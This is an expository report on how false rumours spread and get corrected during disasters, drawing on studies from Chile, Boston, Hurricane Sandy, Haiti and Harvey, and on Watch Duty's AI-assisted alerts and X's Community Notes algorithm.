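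*Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* compares findings from Chile and Boston with a study of the 2011 riots in England, where users did correct false rumors but sometimes slowly, and calls the evidence inconclusive. But much of the conflict between these findings comes from how the researchers counted.

In the rumor about the girl, 98 percent of the false tweets were retweets, compared with 48 percent of the corrections. Without retweets, Maddock and colleagues' figures leave roughly 2,200 false tweets and 1,000 corrections. That ratio of about 2 to 1 is much closer to the ratio in Chile. Counting every retweet gives a better idea of what people scrolling through Twitter saw, but the count without retweets is better for judging how many people reached a view separately, since a retweet adds little evidence of that.

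The choice of rumors also affects the results. The Boston team found theirs through popular hashtags, which favours rumors that had already spread widely. The result from Chile depends heavily on whether the sample includes the Valparaíso warning.

The events also differed in how many of the people tweeting could check the claims. Several of the false Chilean claims concerned things that people nearby could see, such as a broken water tower or an erupting volcano, and sampling by time zone favoured people in the region. Hardly anyone tweeting about the marathon could know who had died. Fewer than 1 percent of the Boston tweets included coordinates. Among those, the Tripathi rumor had eight tweets from within 50 miles of the city, and no other rumor had more than one. It was also the only rumor that corrections eventually overtook. This fits the explanation that rumors are corrected more when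 people nearby can check them, but eight tweets are too few to prove it.

### Denials as a warning signal

If people deny false claims more often than true ones, software could use denials to flag likely rumors. The Chilean figures seem to support this. For six of the seven false rumors, at least 27 percent of the tweets that took a position or asked a question were denials. The highest share for any true claim was 3 percent. A threshold of 10 percent would have flagged every false rumor except the one about looting in Santiago, and no true claims.

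In Boston, the same alarm would have missed the largest rumor, because corrections made up only about 2 percent of the relevant tweets. It would have caught that rumor if it had ignored retweets, since corrections were about 30 percent of the original tweets. It would have missed the rumor about special forces either way. Starbird and colleagues observed that the people correcting that rumor were talking to each other rather than to the people spreading it.

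Even a working alarm may come late. The rumor about the girl began at about 7:15 pm and was spreading fast by 8:15, but corrections were rare until 9:50. At that point false tweets were peaking at more than 2,200 per ten minutes. Corrections peaked within the next hour, at 56 per ten minutes.

Castillo and colleagues also tried a broader automatic test that combined question marks, links, account details and retweeting patterns. Their best program sorted 62 percent of news topics correctly, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common answer. It predicted whether paid readers found a topic believable, which is easier to label than whether the topic was true.

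A denial is therefore a good reason for an analyst to look more closely. It may also identify a useful witness, since someone who writes that the volcano is quiet may be looking at it. In the first hours, a lack of denials is very weak evidence that a report is true. People can also fake denials to discredit a true report, and none of these tests covered that possibility.

### Hurricane Sandy and the people who passed on fakes

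In *Faking Sandy*, Gupta, Lamba and colleagues studied images shared on Twitter about Hurricane Sandy, which hit the eastern United States in October 2012. Among 1.8 million tweets, they found 10,350 that linked to any of eight fake pictures, including sharks in the streets and a doctored New York skyline. They identified fakes using lists published by the Guardian and other outlets, so the study leaves out any fake that nobody had exposed.

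Retweets made up 86 percent of the tweets with fake images, and thirty of the more than 10,000 accounts involved were behind 90 percent of the retweets. The images had been on Twitter for about 12 hours before retweets suddenly surged. An analyst who could trace the retweets would have had thirty accounts to look into.

Tracing followers would not have found those accounts, because only 11 percent of the retweet links ran between users who followed one another. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people found the pictures through searches and trending topics. An aggregator that treats two accounts as independent because neither follows the other would therefore have been wrong about most of these copies.

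Account details were little help in identifying fake images. A program that used only details such as an account's age and number of followers told fake images from real ones 53 to 56 percent of the time, when guessing would score 50. A program that used the text and features of the tweet reached 97 percent, but the researchers acknowledge that this may be because many of the tweets were near copies of one another. It might do much worse on new images.

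Few people who spread false rumors later deleted or corrected their posts. *Rumor response, debunking response, and decision makings of misinformed Twitter users* (2018) looked at four false rumors from Hurricane Sandy and the Boston Marathon bombing, including a story that the New York Stock Exchange had flooded. Its abstract concludes that most users who spread the rumors did nothing on their accounts to remedy this. University at Buffalo's *During disasters, active Twitter users likely to spread falsehoods* (2018) reports that in this study, 86 to 91 percent of the users who reacted to a rumor spread it, 5 to 9 percent asked whether it was true, and 1 to 9 percent expressed doubt. After Twitter users and news outlets had debunked the rumors, fewer than 10 percent of the spreaders deleted their posts and fewer than 20 percent posted a clarification.

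The first of these figures comes from a study that left out everyone who saw a rumor and ignored it, so it cannot measure how likely a person who saw one was to spread it. *Misinformation debunking and cross-platform information sharing through Twitter* (Hunt, Wang and Zhuang, 2020), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a colleague, nevertheless describes the result as applying to users "exposed to false information". The share among all people who saw the rumors could be far lower.

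Deletion was more common in at least one emergency, the 2013 attack on the Westgate shopping mall in Kenya. *Twitter in the Cross Fire* found that users had often removed photographs wrongly said to show the attackers, some of which had been retweeted hundreds of times. Deleting a post does not remove the claim from a summary that already contains it, unless the system rechecks its sources.

Posting a newer fact does not stop the old one from spreading either. In *Self-correcting mechanisms and echo-effects in social media*, Jong analysed 58,931 tweets from the six hours after a gunman entered a Dutch television studio in 2015. Older tweets kept spreading after the same source had posted new facts. Two of the rumors in the tweets began as jokes that readers took seriously.

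### What official denials did

After the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, gas tanks exploded near Urayasu, and a rumor spread that chemically contaminated rain would fall. According to *Rumor Diffusion and Convergence during the 3.11 Earthquake*, the first correction appeared 90 minutes after the first rumor tweet and had no visible effect. About 21 hours after the rumor began, Urayasu's city hall denied the rumor on its website and to some 15,000 Twitter followers. Corrections then spread quickly and the rumor soon disappeared.

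An official denial can also come much sooner. During a hostage crisis in Sydney in December 2014, a radio host reported that police were raiding homes in a largely Muslim suburb, but the officers were touring a mosque. University of Washington's *The Twittersphere does listen to the voice of reason sometimes* (2016) recounts that nearly all the tweets affirming the raids came in the first 80 minutes, most of them from five accounts and the users who retweeted them. Then the federal police denied the raids in a single tweet, and tweets affirming the rumor never picked up again.

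The same researchers studied a January 2015 rumor that hijackers had taken a WestJet flight to Mexico. The airline denied it about half an hour after it surfaced, when staff were nearly sure it was false but could not yet speak to the crew. The airline confirmed the denial five minutes later. Denying the rumor early was probably the right decision, since waiting would have let it grow. But a system that marked the claim as refuted during those five minutes would have shown more certainty than the airline had.

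Hunt and colleagues tracked a rumor that shelters were checking immigration status during Hurricanes Harvey and Irma in 2017. Among denials from verified accounts, those posted by government accounts received about 90 percent of the retweets. The sample contains only eight new tweets spreading the rumor after the official statements in Harvey, and five in Irma. But the sample was incomplete, and the researchers searched in English, while many of the people with the most to fear from the rumor probably discussed it in Spanish.

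During Hurricane Irma, a sheriff's tweet helped start a false rumor that shelters would turn away people without papers. The sheriff, in Polk County, Florida, tweeted that officers would check identity documents at every shelter to keep out sex offenders, and many readers took this as a threat to undocumented immigrants. The tweet got 4,247 retweets, while the sheriff's clarification two days later got 14. FEMA's rumor-control page listed the rumor as "Shelters and ID Checks", so a careless summary could easily have reported that the ID checks were a myth, even though the sheriff had announced them.

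Rumors do not always decline after a denial. *COVID-19–Related Rumor Content, Transmission, and Clarification Strategies in China* compared media reports before and after health authorities refuted four rumors. The share of reports that carried the rumor fell in three cases but rose from 11 to 60 percent in the fourth. When a rumor does end after a denial, it is hard to tell how much the denial contributed, because most rumors fade eventually. The Sydney and WestJet cases are weak evidence of how often denials work, since both are successes.

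### Synthetic images in 2025 and 2026

As Hurricane Melissa crossed the Caribbean in October 2025, shark hoaxes circulated again, this time as AI-generated video. One clip showed four sharks in a Jamaican hotel pool, and another AI-generated clip showed Kingston's airport in ruins. PBS's *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (2025) reported that these and similar videos had drawn millions of views.

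Labels and watermarks helped only in part. EBU Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* describes a video with almost half a million views and no AI label, which journalists identified as AI-generated through a hidden watermark that Google's software adds. Many other generators don't add one. Labels can also be lost when people copy a video. Elmas (2025), in *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online*, traced a clip circulating as real footage to a TikTok post that had labelled it as AI-generated.

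The Weather Network's *Fake AI storm images overwhelm feeds, burying real Hurricane Melissa updates* describes some viewers making the opposite mistake and doubting a genuine video from the US Air Force crew that flies into hurricanes. Such doubts could make denials a less reliable warning that a claim is false. In Chile almost nobody denied the true claims, but if viewers now routinely call real footage fake, true reports will draw denials too.

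It is still unclear how common synthetic images are among disaster posts. View counts cover only the examples that journalists chose. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) analyses published fact checks, including one of a Melissa video, so it covers only what fact-checkers examined. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) likewise collects known incidents, including a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing. The Chinese authorities detained its publisher even though the post carried an AI label.

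Estimates of the prevalence of false claims of all kinds vary widely. In *MASH* (2025), a collection of posts from several platforms about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, the share of false claims peaked at around 40 percent. Arahmouch (2025), in *Al-Haouz Earthquake Misinformation Crisis in Morocco*, sorted about 9,000 tweets about a 2023 earthquake and found that a clear minority were misinformation. Sensationalist reporting, which another researcher might not have counted as false, made up 60 percent of that misinformation. It would be unwise to use a figure from one disaster as the prior probability for the next.

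### Missing people and unseen decisions

These archives represent some people much better than others. Only about 1 percent of the Sandy tweets (about 19,000 of 1.8 million) carried coordinates, so a map of them shows where a small and possibly unusual group of users was. *An Exploration of Social Media in Extreme Events* (Oh, Kwon and Rao, 2010) analysed 962 English tweets about the 2010 Haiti earthquake with the hashtag #haitiearthquake. It excluded the more popular #Haiti, which returned over 3,000 tweets a day, partly because many were in Creole and French, and so it leaves out the languages that most Haitians speak. None of the Chile, Boston, Sandy or Haiti studies measured the income of the people posting, so they cannot show whether people in poorer districts posted less than the damage there warranted.

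The records also often lack the first hours, when a commander most needs to know how rumors behave. The Boston collection began more than two and a half hours after the explosions and later broke down several times. Maddock and colleagues had to drop two rumors because they had lost more than half of the tweets.

The number of posts is also a poor measure of how many people saw them. ISD's *AI-generated videos of Hurricane Melissa undermine public safety* (2025) notes that 33 posts with false claims about Hurricane Helene drew more than 160 million views. View counts do not show who believed a claim.

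Archives of public posts contain no dispatch logs, so the Boston tweets show that thousands of people passed on Tripathi's name, but not whether any police officer spent time on it. Hunt and colleagues warn that the shelter rumor could have kept thousands of immigrants from seeking safety, but tweets cannot show how many stayed away. They do mention one rumor with a known effect, from after the 2017 bombing of the Manchester Arena in England, when parents went to a Holiday Inn to look for children who were not there.

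Responders may also have ignored reports that were true. According to *How Information Snowballs* (2016), emergency responders named misinformation as one reason they were reluctant to act on information from social media. None of these collections would show that a crew stayed at the station because nobody trusted a correct post.

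## Field studies of volunteer verification

Archives of public posts leave out the phone calls and private messages people use to check claims, so researchers have studied the people who do the checking. Many are digital volunteers, whom *Designing for the Deluge* (2014) defines as people outside the disaster who use social media and other online tools to help with the response.

### How a volunteer checks a call for help

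In an invented example, a volunteer sees a post at two in the afternoon during a flood that reads "Family of five on the roof, 14 Mill Lane, please share". The post includes a photograph, and forty accounts have posted the same words.

The volunteer first looks for the original author by searching for the exact wording and for earlier copies of the picture. The oldest copy is from six in the morning and was written by a cousin who lives in another city. The forty posts therefore all repeat one second-hand report that is eight hours old.

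Next the volunteer asks the cousin which town the family is in, how many people are there, whether anyone is hurt, and when and on what number the family last made contact. Open questions such as "Where is the water now?" work better here than "Is the water up to the roof?", which can lead the cousin to say yes.

The photograph needs a separate check, because a real plea can come with an old picture. The volunteer compares the roofline and street with satellite or street-level images, and the sky with that morning's weather records. A matching roofline shows where someone took the picture but not when. If the picture shows bright sun and the records show continuous rain, the picture is old, though the family could still be on the roof.

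The volunteer then calls the family or, if they can't be reached, someone nearby who has not seen the post, such as a neighbour or a shopkeeper. This is usually the first step that produces new evidence about the family itself.

After the call, the volunteer records the status of the report. A note such as "Neighbour saw two adults and three children on the roof at 14:20" takes a few seconds longer to write than "verified" but is far more useful to a boat crew. Finally, somebody has to close the case, but only once the family confirms that it is safe, because a boat that has been sent may never arrive.

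Volunteers can't do all this for every post, so they need to decide which posts to check first. After a training simulation for students, the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative recommended verifying events by priority, rather than solely by the number of duplicate messages. In the invented case, a single post about a family whose house is filling with water should come before forty copies of one about a closed shop.

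### Haiti, 2010

On 12 January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck near Port-au-Prince, Haiti. Within hours, a public map of needs went online. Students at Tufts University's Fletcher School managed the map, which ran on software that the nonprofit Ushahidi had first developed during political violence in Kenya in 2008. People in Haiti could text their location and needs to a free number, 4636. Local and international groups, including the US military, built the complex phone system behind the number within days, according to ICT4Peace, which promotes the use of information technology in crises.

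Volunteers who spoke Haitian Creole translated the texts, located them and sorted them by type. They turned about 80,000 messages into some 45,000 relevant reports without duplicates. According to Standby Task Force's *Haiti's Viral Volunteers*, some reports then went straight to emergency responders. Nieman Lab summarized a study that found the text lines and maps would have been less effective without radio, in a country where only 52 percent of people could read.

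Removing irrelevant and repeated messages does not verify the rest. The United States Institute of Peace's *Crowdsourcing Crisis Information in Disaster-Affected Haiti* (2010) found that responders used the Ushahidi map, but that verification and triage were the hardest part of the work. Volunteers improvised both by hand. Responders' use of the map doesn't show that it changed where they went or saved lives.

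People who took part still disagree about who deserves the credit. *The first full report about Mission 4636*, a summary by the text line's coordinator, argues that Haitians and those working most closely with them did the most work and were the fastest and most accurate. Earlier accounts had credited international organisations with most of the work, often by exaggerating the role of software that handled 5 percent of the data. The coordinator has an obvious interest in who gets the credit, but the claim about accuracy is plausible, because a text that gives a location as "behind the old market" is only useful to someone who knows which market people mean.

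The Haiti effort led to more permanent groups. Ushahidi helped set up the Standby Task Force, a pool of trained volunteers who can start work immediately after a disaster. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Open Source for Humanitarian Action* reports that a UN official valued the idea enough to ask Ushahidi for help when the Libyan civil war intensified in March 2011, but adds that the practical effect of the improvements was not yet known. Another group, Humanity Road, grew out of volunteering on Twitter. *Working & Sustaining the Virtual “Disaster Desk”* (Palen, 2013) describes its early online tasks as verifying information, routing it to people who could act, and matching needs to offers.

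### The Twitter volunteers

In *Voluntweeters*, Starbird and Palen studied some of the people who relayed pleas from Haiti. Their research group had promoted a format called Tweak the Tweet, which used tags to mark the need, the place and the contact so that a computer could read them. The group hoped that people in Haiti would use it, but only four did. Another 74 users used it to rewrite information from elsewhere. Starbird and Palen collected 292,928 tweets from 339 accounts and interviewed 19 of the 74 by email.

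Most of the volunteers had not known each other before, and at first few knew how to help. Some began by copying reports from the Ushahidi map into tweets. Over time they started checking the reports, especially the date of origin, and calling or emailing the contacts listed in them. They also asked each other whether a case was still open. In one exchange on 18 January, two volunteers dealt with two requests for transport in 34 minutes. The exchange ends with one of them writing that a truck "has been arranged", so it doesn't show whether the truck arrived.

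A volunteer who rewrote one tweet to fit a format left out important details. The original gave a woman's name, address and phone number and asked for food and water for four children, toddlers and a pregnant woman. The new version kept her name, address and number, along with the account that had posted the plea, but didn't mention the children or the pregnancy. A crew with ten such requests would have had no reason to go to her first. But because the volunteer had kept the source and the number, anyone could have recovered the missing facts with one call.

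The format also made reports look more reliable. One interviewee noticed that she took tweets in the format more seriously, so she used it for information she had confirmed. Several others mentioned checking information before passing it on, but the format did not require this, so a reader who took the tags as proof of a check would sometimes have been wrong. Readers could make the same mistake with an AI draft laid out as a situation report.

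The interviews are good evidence of how the volunteers worked, but weak evidence of their accuracy. One volunteer said she would never know whether her tweets had helped. Starbird and Palen began the interviews in the summer, about six months after the earthquake. By then some accounts had gone quiet or disappeared, so the sample probably leaves out volunteers exhausted by the work. Fifteen of the 19 interviewees had been in the United States or Canada during the response.

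Evaluators can put that question to the organisations that received the reports. In *Independent Evaluation of the Ushahidi Haiti Project*, Morrow, Mock and colleagues (2011) examined how widely organisations used the Haiti map and whether it met real needs between 12 and 26 January 2010. Such an evaluation depends on what busy people remember, and it can hardly establish what they would have done without the map.

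Message logs do not depend on memory, but they record only what passed through the system. In one volunteer operation in the Philippines, at least three people looked at each of about 30,000 tweets. They agreed that some 3,800 were relevant, and about 600 reached the public map. Agreement among three readers is a good check on whether they understood a tweet, but not on whether the tweet was true. Somebody would have had to visit or call a random sample of the mapped places to learn what share of the reports were true.

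### Lists of addresses in Houston and Türkiye

When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in August 2017, residents posted their addresses online, and volunteers passed them to others with private boats. Rescue requests like these can be accurate when posted but out of date an hour later, because a neighbour has already picked up the family.

Phoning households before sending a boat can save boat time. Suppose, for illustration, that only a quarter of the households on a list still need a boat and that each trip takes 40 minutes. A crew that works down the list makes an average of four trips, or 160 minutes of boat time, per rescue. If a volunteer first spends five minutes phoning each household, and all of them answer, each rescue takes an average of 20 minutes of calls and 40 minutes of boat time. A household that doesn't answer should stay on the list, since its phone may not be working.

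Duplicate posts also need care. Three relatives may post one family's address with three spellings, which would send three boats to one house. But two families in the same apartment building may post the same address, and a program that merges their posts could leave one family behind. Merging copies is the right way to judge whether a claim is true, as the bridge example showed, but a rescue list also needs the number of people at each address. If the volunteer can still find out who wrote each post, the writer can usually clarify in one message which family it describes and how many people are there.

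On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes nine hours apart devastated southern Türkiye. Relatives posted the addresses of people under the rubble, and volunteer programmers built tools that extracted addresses from such posts and mapped them. *AI-Driven Disaster Response and Displacement Monitoring* (2026) describes a research system for similar material. The system kept only tweets that named places such as provinces and districts, which left about two million tweets and 627,000 images. The language model Mistral NeMo then searched for reports of missing people, requests for or offers of shelter, and general calls for help. The study left out Syria, which the earthquakes also hit, because little social media data was available there.

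The researchers tested the sorting on 500 tweets drawn at random from the two million. That is enough for a rough overall score but may be too few to measure performance on the rarest and most urgent posts. If 2 percent of the tweets concerned missing people, the sample would contain about ten of them. If the model missed three of those ten, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. The full collection would contain 40,000 such tweets, so the model could miss between about 2,700 and 26,000 of them.

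A rescue also requires more than a correct label. The earthquakes hit 125 districts, so the collection held an average of 16,000 tweets per district, and a crew cannot find a building from the district's name alone. A test of an address tool would have to count how often it put the marker on the right building and how often somebody there still needed help. Checking the location takes only the text and a good map, but finding out whether somebody still needed help requires a call or a visit.

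### Watch Duty

Watch Duty, an American nonprofit, runs an app that reports wildfires and, since June 2026, floods. The nonprofit screens its volunteers much more strictly than the Haiti projects could. Its *Help Protect Communities* lists an application, a panel interview, a background check and training for volunteers. Many of the volunteers are current or former firefighters and dispatchers. At the end of 2025, Watch Duty had 26 paid reporters and 292 volunteers.

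Watch Duty's work begins when an automated system picks up an emergency dispatch and notifies the team. Reporters for the region then monitor radio scanners, cameras, satellite data and official announcements. Watch Duty states on its methods page that the team waits for an official report from personnel at the scene, and notifies the public if it sees a potential threat to life or property.

KPBS's *Watch Duty app is revolutionizing how residents, firefighters stay updated on wildfires* (2025) describes how one reporter, Liam Winstead, checked a notification that suggested a grass fire near a mall in Carlsbad, California, along State Route 78. He searched live camera views for smoke, checked a traffic map for a slowdown that might show where the fire was, and listened to two radio feeds, one in each ear. After he and a volunteer colleague confirmed that the fire was real and endangered residents,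 he sent an alert to more than half a million phones.

Some of these checks add more than others. Smoke on a camera is evidence independent of the caller who reported the fire. A colleague who hears the same dispatch can catch a misheard street name, but cannot tell whether the caller was mistaken. Even a confirmed fire may not need an alert, for example if it is in an empty lot. Winstead told KPBS that judging where a fire will spread, and which communities it will reach, requires local knowledge.

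Watch Duty's method depends on radio traffic that the public can hear. Government Technology's *Popular Wildfire App Highlights the Radio Encryption Dilemma* describes how the app's rise has intensified a debate over public access to that traffic. If an agency encrypts its radio, Watch Duty's reporters lose both the first warning and much of the information they use to check it.

Watch Duty uses AI to find and sort information, but people write the alerts. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls relying completely on automation "dangerous". According to the report, AI helps the reporters by detecting smoke in images, extracting information from officials' emails and documents, and transcribing radio speech.

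The radio tool went into use in 2026 and runs on Google's Gemini model. It spots wildfire dispatches in under 30 seconds, according to *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (Andersson and Chew, 2026), an announcement on Google's blog. A Taiwanese news report, *Watch Duty用Gemini轉錄消防無線電，警報仍由人確認* (林, 2026), explains that this time covers only the prompt to the staff, who must still check the fire and write the alert. During the Railroad Fire in Washington State in July 2026, the tool flagged the first dispatch in under 30 seconds. The team then confirmed the fire and sent the service's first critical alert at night.

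On poor-quality recordings, the share of words the software got wrong fell from 38 to 22 percent. That is a large improvement, but the average doesn't distinguish a harmless error in "uh, copy that" from an error in "78" that could point the cameras at the wrong highway. 林 notes that Google published no figures for false alarms or missed fires. Missed fires matter more to a reporter who depends on the tool, because a false alarm takes a minute to dismiss but a missed fire produces no alert.

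### Which parts AI can take over

AI can now do much of the Haiti volunteers' computer work, such as translating, finding earlier copies of a post, extracting names and numbers, comparing a photograph with a map and writing a message to the author. In *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (Falconer, 2026), an American wildfire official welcomed help in separating "noise from reality". Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* goes further, describing AI as able to gather, verify and map information in real time. The claims about gathering and mapping are fair, but AI can verify information only where independent evidence already exists online, such as footage from a camera pointed at the hillside in question.

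Often the information needed to check a summary doesn't exist yet, and somebody has to ask a person who can see the place. Software could make that call, but the call's value depends on what the neighbour says, and a frightened neighbour may speak more freely to a caller who knows the street. Local knowledge also helps callers choose whom to call. A resident may know that the shop by the river floods first and that its owner lives upstairs.

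An aggregator that replaces posts with a summary can make all of this harder. Without the original post, a volunteer has no author to question and no phone number. They can't see that the writer was a cousin in another city, or that a reply from noon says the family is safe. Nobody can tell the writer that help has arrived, so the plea keeps circulating. The rewritten tweet about the woman in Haiti left out her children, but she could still be reached because the volunteer had kept her number. If volunteers had only had a summary such as "several families near the French institute need food", they would have had nobody to call.

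### Fatigue, language, privacy and liability

One objection to relying on volunteers is that the work can exhaust them. Some of the Haiti volunteers tweeted for 16 hours a day or more, and one told Starbird and Palen that she still had nightmares about the cries for help. Watch Duty addresses this by organising the work. CapRadio's *Watch Duty, the fire tracking app used by millions, expands* (2026) reports that about two dozen staff and more than 100 volunteers covered the Los Angeles fires of January 2025. The radio operators slept in shifts, and the organisation paid for mental health support. Transcription should also spare operators hours of listening to static, though they will still have to hear the distressing calls.

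Language is a harder problem for software that listens to the public. FireRescue1's *Seattle FD ignored years-old equity warnings before deploying AI on 911 calls* (2026) describes a 2019 memo warning that AI could introduce bias related to callers' accents, disabilities and race. The fire department had not addressed the warning when it began using AI on live medical calls in 2023, and experts have called for it to suspend the system until it completes a public evaluation. The article doesn't show that the software misjudged any caller, but nobody can rule that out without that evaluation. For Taiwan, where Google has published no test on local radio, 林 recommends first trying such tools on recordings that already have human transcripts, to see how they handle place names, numbers, fire terms and several people talking at once. The Haitian text line avoided much of the problem by using people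 who spoke the language.

The details that make a plea easy to verify also expose the person who wrote it. Volunteers in Haiti publicly reposted names, addresses and phone numbers, which thieves could have used as well as rescuers. Some volunteers moved their conversations to private tools, mainly to keep out strangers and misinformation. That protects people better, but outsiders can't see that someone has already checked or solved a case. An aggregator could reasonably hide a phone number from the public, but hiding it from the dispatcher too would remove the quickest way to check the plea.

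The last objection concerns responsibility for mistakes. A spokesperson for Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, told KPBS that apps using unverified sources risk inadvertently spreading inaccurate information, and that people should not regard them as official sources. Watch Duty replied that it complements official channels and does not replace them, and it has a code of conduct for its reporters. Neither answer settles who would be liable if a family stayed at home because of a wrong update. But official channels can also fail people. John Mills co-founded Watch Duty in 2021 after a fire burned near his home in Northern California and he received no official alert.

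## What platform moderation does during an emergency

Volunteers and AI aggregators can check only the posts that reach them. Platforms decide which posts stay up, how widely they spread and what appears beside them, so moderation changes the evidence before anyone assesses it.

### What happens to a post

Suppose someone wrongly posts during a flood that the dam above a town has burst. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, could respond in several ways. According to *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, Meta removes some harmful misinformation, reduces the reach of posts that outside fact-checkers have rated false, and labels others. Meta counts notes written by users as labels.

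| The platform | Readers see | An aggregator may see |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the post | Nothing, or a notice | Nothing if it collects later, or the full claim if it collected earlier |
| Reduces its reach | The post, if they look for it | The post, with fewer copies and replies |
| Adds a general label | The post and a link to background information | The post, perhaps with a label that doesn't address the claim |
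| Attaches a note | The post and a specific correction | The post, and the note only if it collects notes too |

Reducing a post's reach also reduces the number of people who might contradict it. If a post about a dam reaches 50 people instead of 50,000, an engineer who can see the dam may never see the post and reply. A system that ranks claims by how often people share them would rank a true report too low if a platform had demoted it by mistake.

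### How Community Notes chooses what to show

X relies mainly on Community Notes, which began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. Users who join as contributors write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An open-source program then selects the notes that everyone sees. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

The program does not simply count votes. It tries to predict each rating with a formula that *Birdwatch* (2022) set out:

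predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, i_u is how generous this rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is once the other terms are accounted for. The last two terms, f_u and f_n, are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. If both are on the same side of zero, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The program derives the scale entirely from past ratings, without data on anyone's politics. An expert told the Oversight Board that in some countries the scale might separate fans of a football star from everyone else.

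The program chooses the values that best predict the ratings, with a penalty for large values. The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the program attributes support to shared viewpoint where it can, and only the remaining support counts toward i_n. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty on i_n has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. A note can appear only if its i_n is at least 0.40 and its f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5.

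Suppose a contributor adds a note to the dam post with a link to the operator's statement that the dam is intact. To keep the arithmetic short, let μ + i_u be 0.3 for every rater, place each rater at +1 or −1 on the viewpoint scale, and hold those values fixed. The program then has to find only the note's two values:

| Ratings of the note | i_n | f_n | Passes both tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful, 10 from each side | 0.48 | 0 | Yes |
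| 20 helpful, all from one side | 0.11 | 0.54 | No |
| 10 helpful from one side, 10 not helpful from the other | 0.14 | 0.46 | No |
| 10 helpful, 5 from each side | 0.37 | 0 | No |
| 12 helpful, 6 from each side | 0.40 | 0 | Just |

In the first row, each rating is 0.7 above what the program predicted from the rater alone. The sum of these differences, divided by 29 ratings (20 real and nine imaginary), is 0.48. The note in the second row is just as popular, but the program attributes nearly all of its support to the raters' shared viewpoint. In the fourth row, the note fails despite unanimous support from both sides because too few people have rated it. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes the real system's further requirements, including a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.

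Requiring agreement across viewpoints reduces one common source of error, political bias, because people on opposite sides are less likely to share it. But both sides may still rely on the same mistaken news story, and none of the raters needs to have seen the dam. Medical reviewers found 97 percent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but the writers of those notes could consult years of published research, which does not exist for a dam that may have burst ten minutes ago.

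### Notes arrive after most of the sharing

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024) compared posts before and after they received a note, using a control group, and estimated that notes cut reposts by 62 percent. A later study estimated 46 percent. Notes reduce a post's total spread much less, because most appear after much of the sharing has happened. Half of the reposts in the first 36 hours came within 5.75 hours, and only 13.5 percent of the notes had appeared by then. If 80 percent of a post's sharing happens before the note, as some studies suggest, a 62 percent cut in the rest reduces the total by only about 12 percent.

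Notes can also draw attention to a post. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reviews evidence that accounts may gain likes and followers after receiving a note, and that replies become angrier. An aggregator that ranks posts higher after a burst of replies could therefore promote a false claim just after contributors corrected it.

Estimates of the delay vary with the topic and the period. For misleading health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 hours before the note received a verdict. Across all topics, Laprevotte cites an average of 26 hours from post to displayed note, while the Oversight Board cites another analysis that found 65.7 hours. A few very slow notes can raise an average a lot, but even the median delays for health posts are too long for a decision about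 evacuating a valley.

Only about 9 percent of notes on X ever appear, according to Laprevotte. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which someone had proposed an accurate note. It found that the note never appeared on 74 percent of them. That figure leaves out misleading posts for which nobody proposed a note, so the share of all misleading posts that go uncorrected must be higher.

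Many notes fail because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes that had passed the main program's other tests but fell short on i_n. About a third had good enough ratings and only needed more ratings like them. Among the older notes in that third, 44 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after their first day.

Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on several measures, as those of five notes that X showed earlier. On past data, this rule would have added 35,945 notes. Notes that X also published would have appeared a median of 0.9 hours sooner. But five established accounts working together could have pushed through 17.7 percent of the notes they targeted, compared with 4 percent under X's rules. In an emergency, that would help someone who wants to discredit a true warning.

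### Figures from disasters

The best-known figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Extreme Weather* (2025). The group examined 300 misleading posts about extreme weather from April 2023 to April 2025, 100 each from X, YouTube and Meta's platforms. The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 accounted for 38 percent of the posts, Hurricane Helene for 14 percent and Hurricane Milton for 5 percent. Only one of the 100 posts on X had a Community Note. Two of Meta's had a fact-check, and none of YouTube's had either.

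The group campaigns to raise the "economic and reputational costs" of hate and disinformation for platforms, and its report includes a request for donations. It chose the most-liked posts from prominent climate change deniers, so its 99 percent figure does not apply to false posts in general. Many of the claims concerned the causes of fires or the politics of aid, where contributors often disagree, and a false report of a closed road might be corrected more often. Still, the researchers linked an independent fact-check for every post, so contributors had a source to cite, at least by the time of the study. YouTube had put general information labels, such as a link to a United Nations page explaining climate change, on 59 of the 100 videos in the study, and software that counted any label as a correction would have misclassified all 59.

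The Oversight Board cites a similar figure from the 2024 riots in Britain. Five accounts that had spread false information posted 1,060 times at the height of the riots, and one of those posts received a note. Some of the posts may not have been false, so this isn't a failure rate either.

### AI writers, Meta's switch and access to data

Since September 2025, X has let AI programs propose Community Notes, but human contributors still decide which ones appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that X's own program wrote 52 percent of the notes shown in June 2026. The number of notes shown each day has risen by 86 percent since X introduced AI writers. The researchers run Community Notes and measure success largely by how many notes contributors accept, which doesn't establish how many are true. In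 February 2026, X also began letting contributors refine drafts written by its AI model Grok, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

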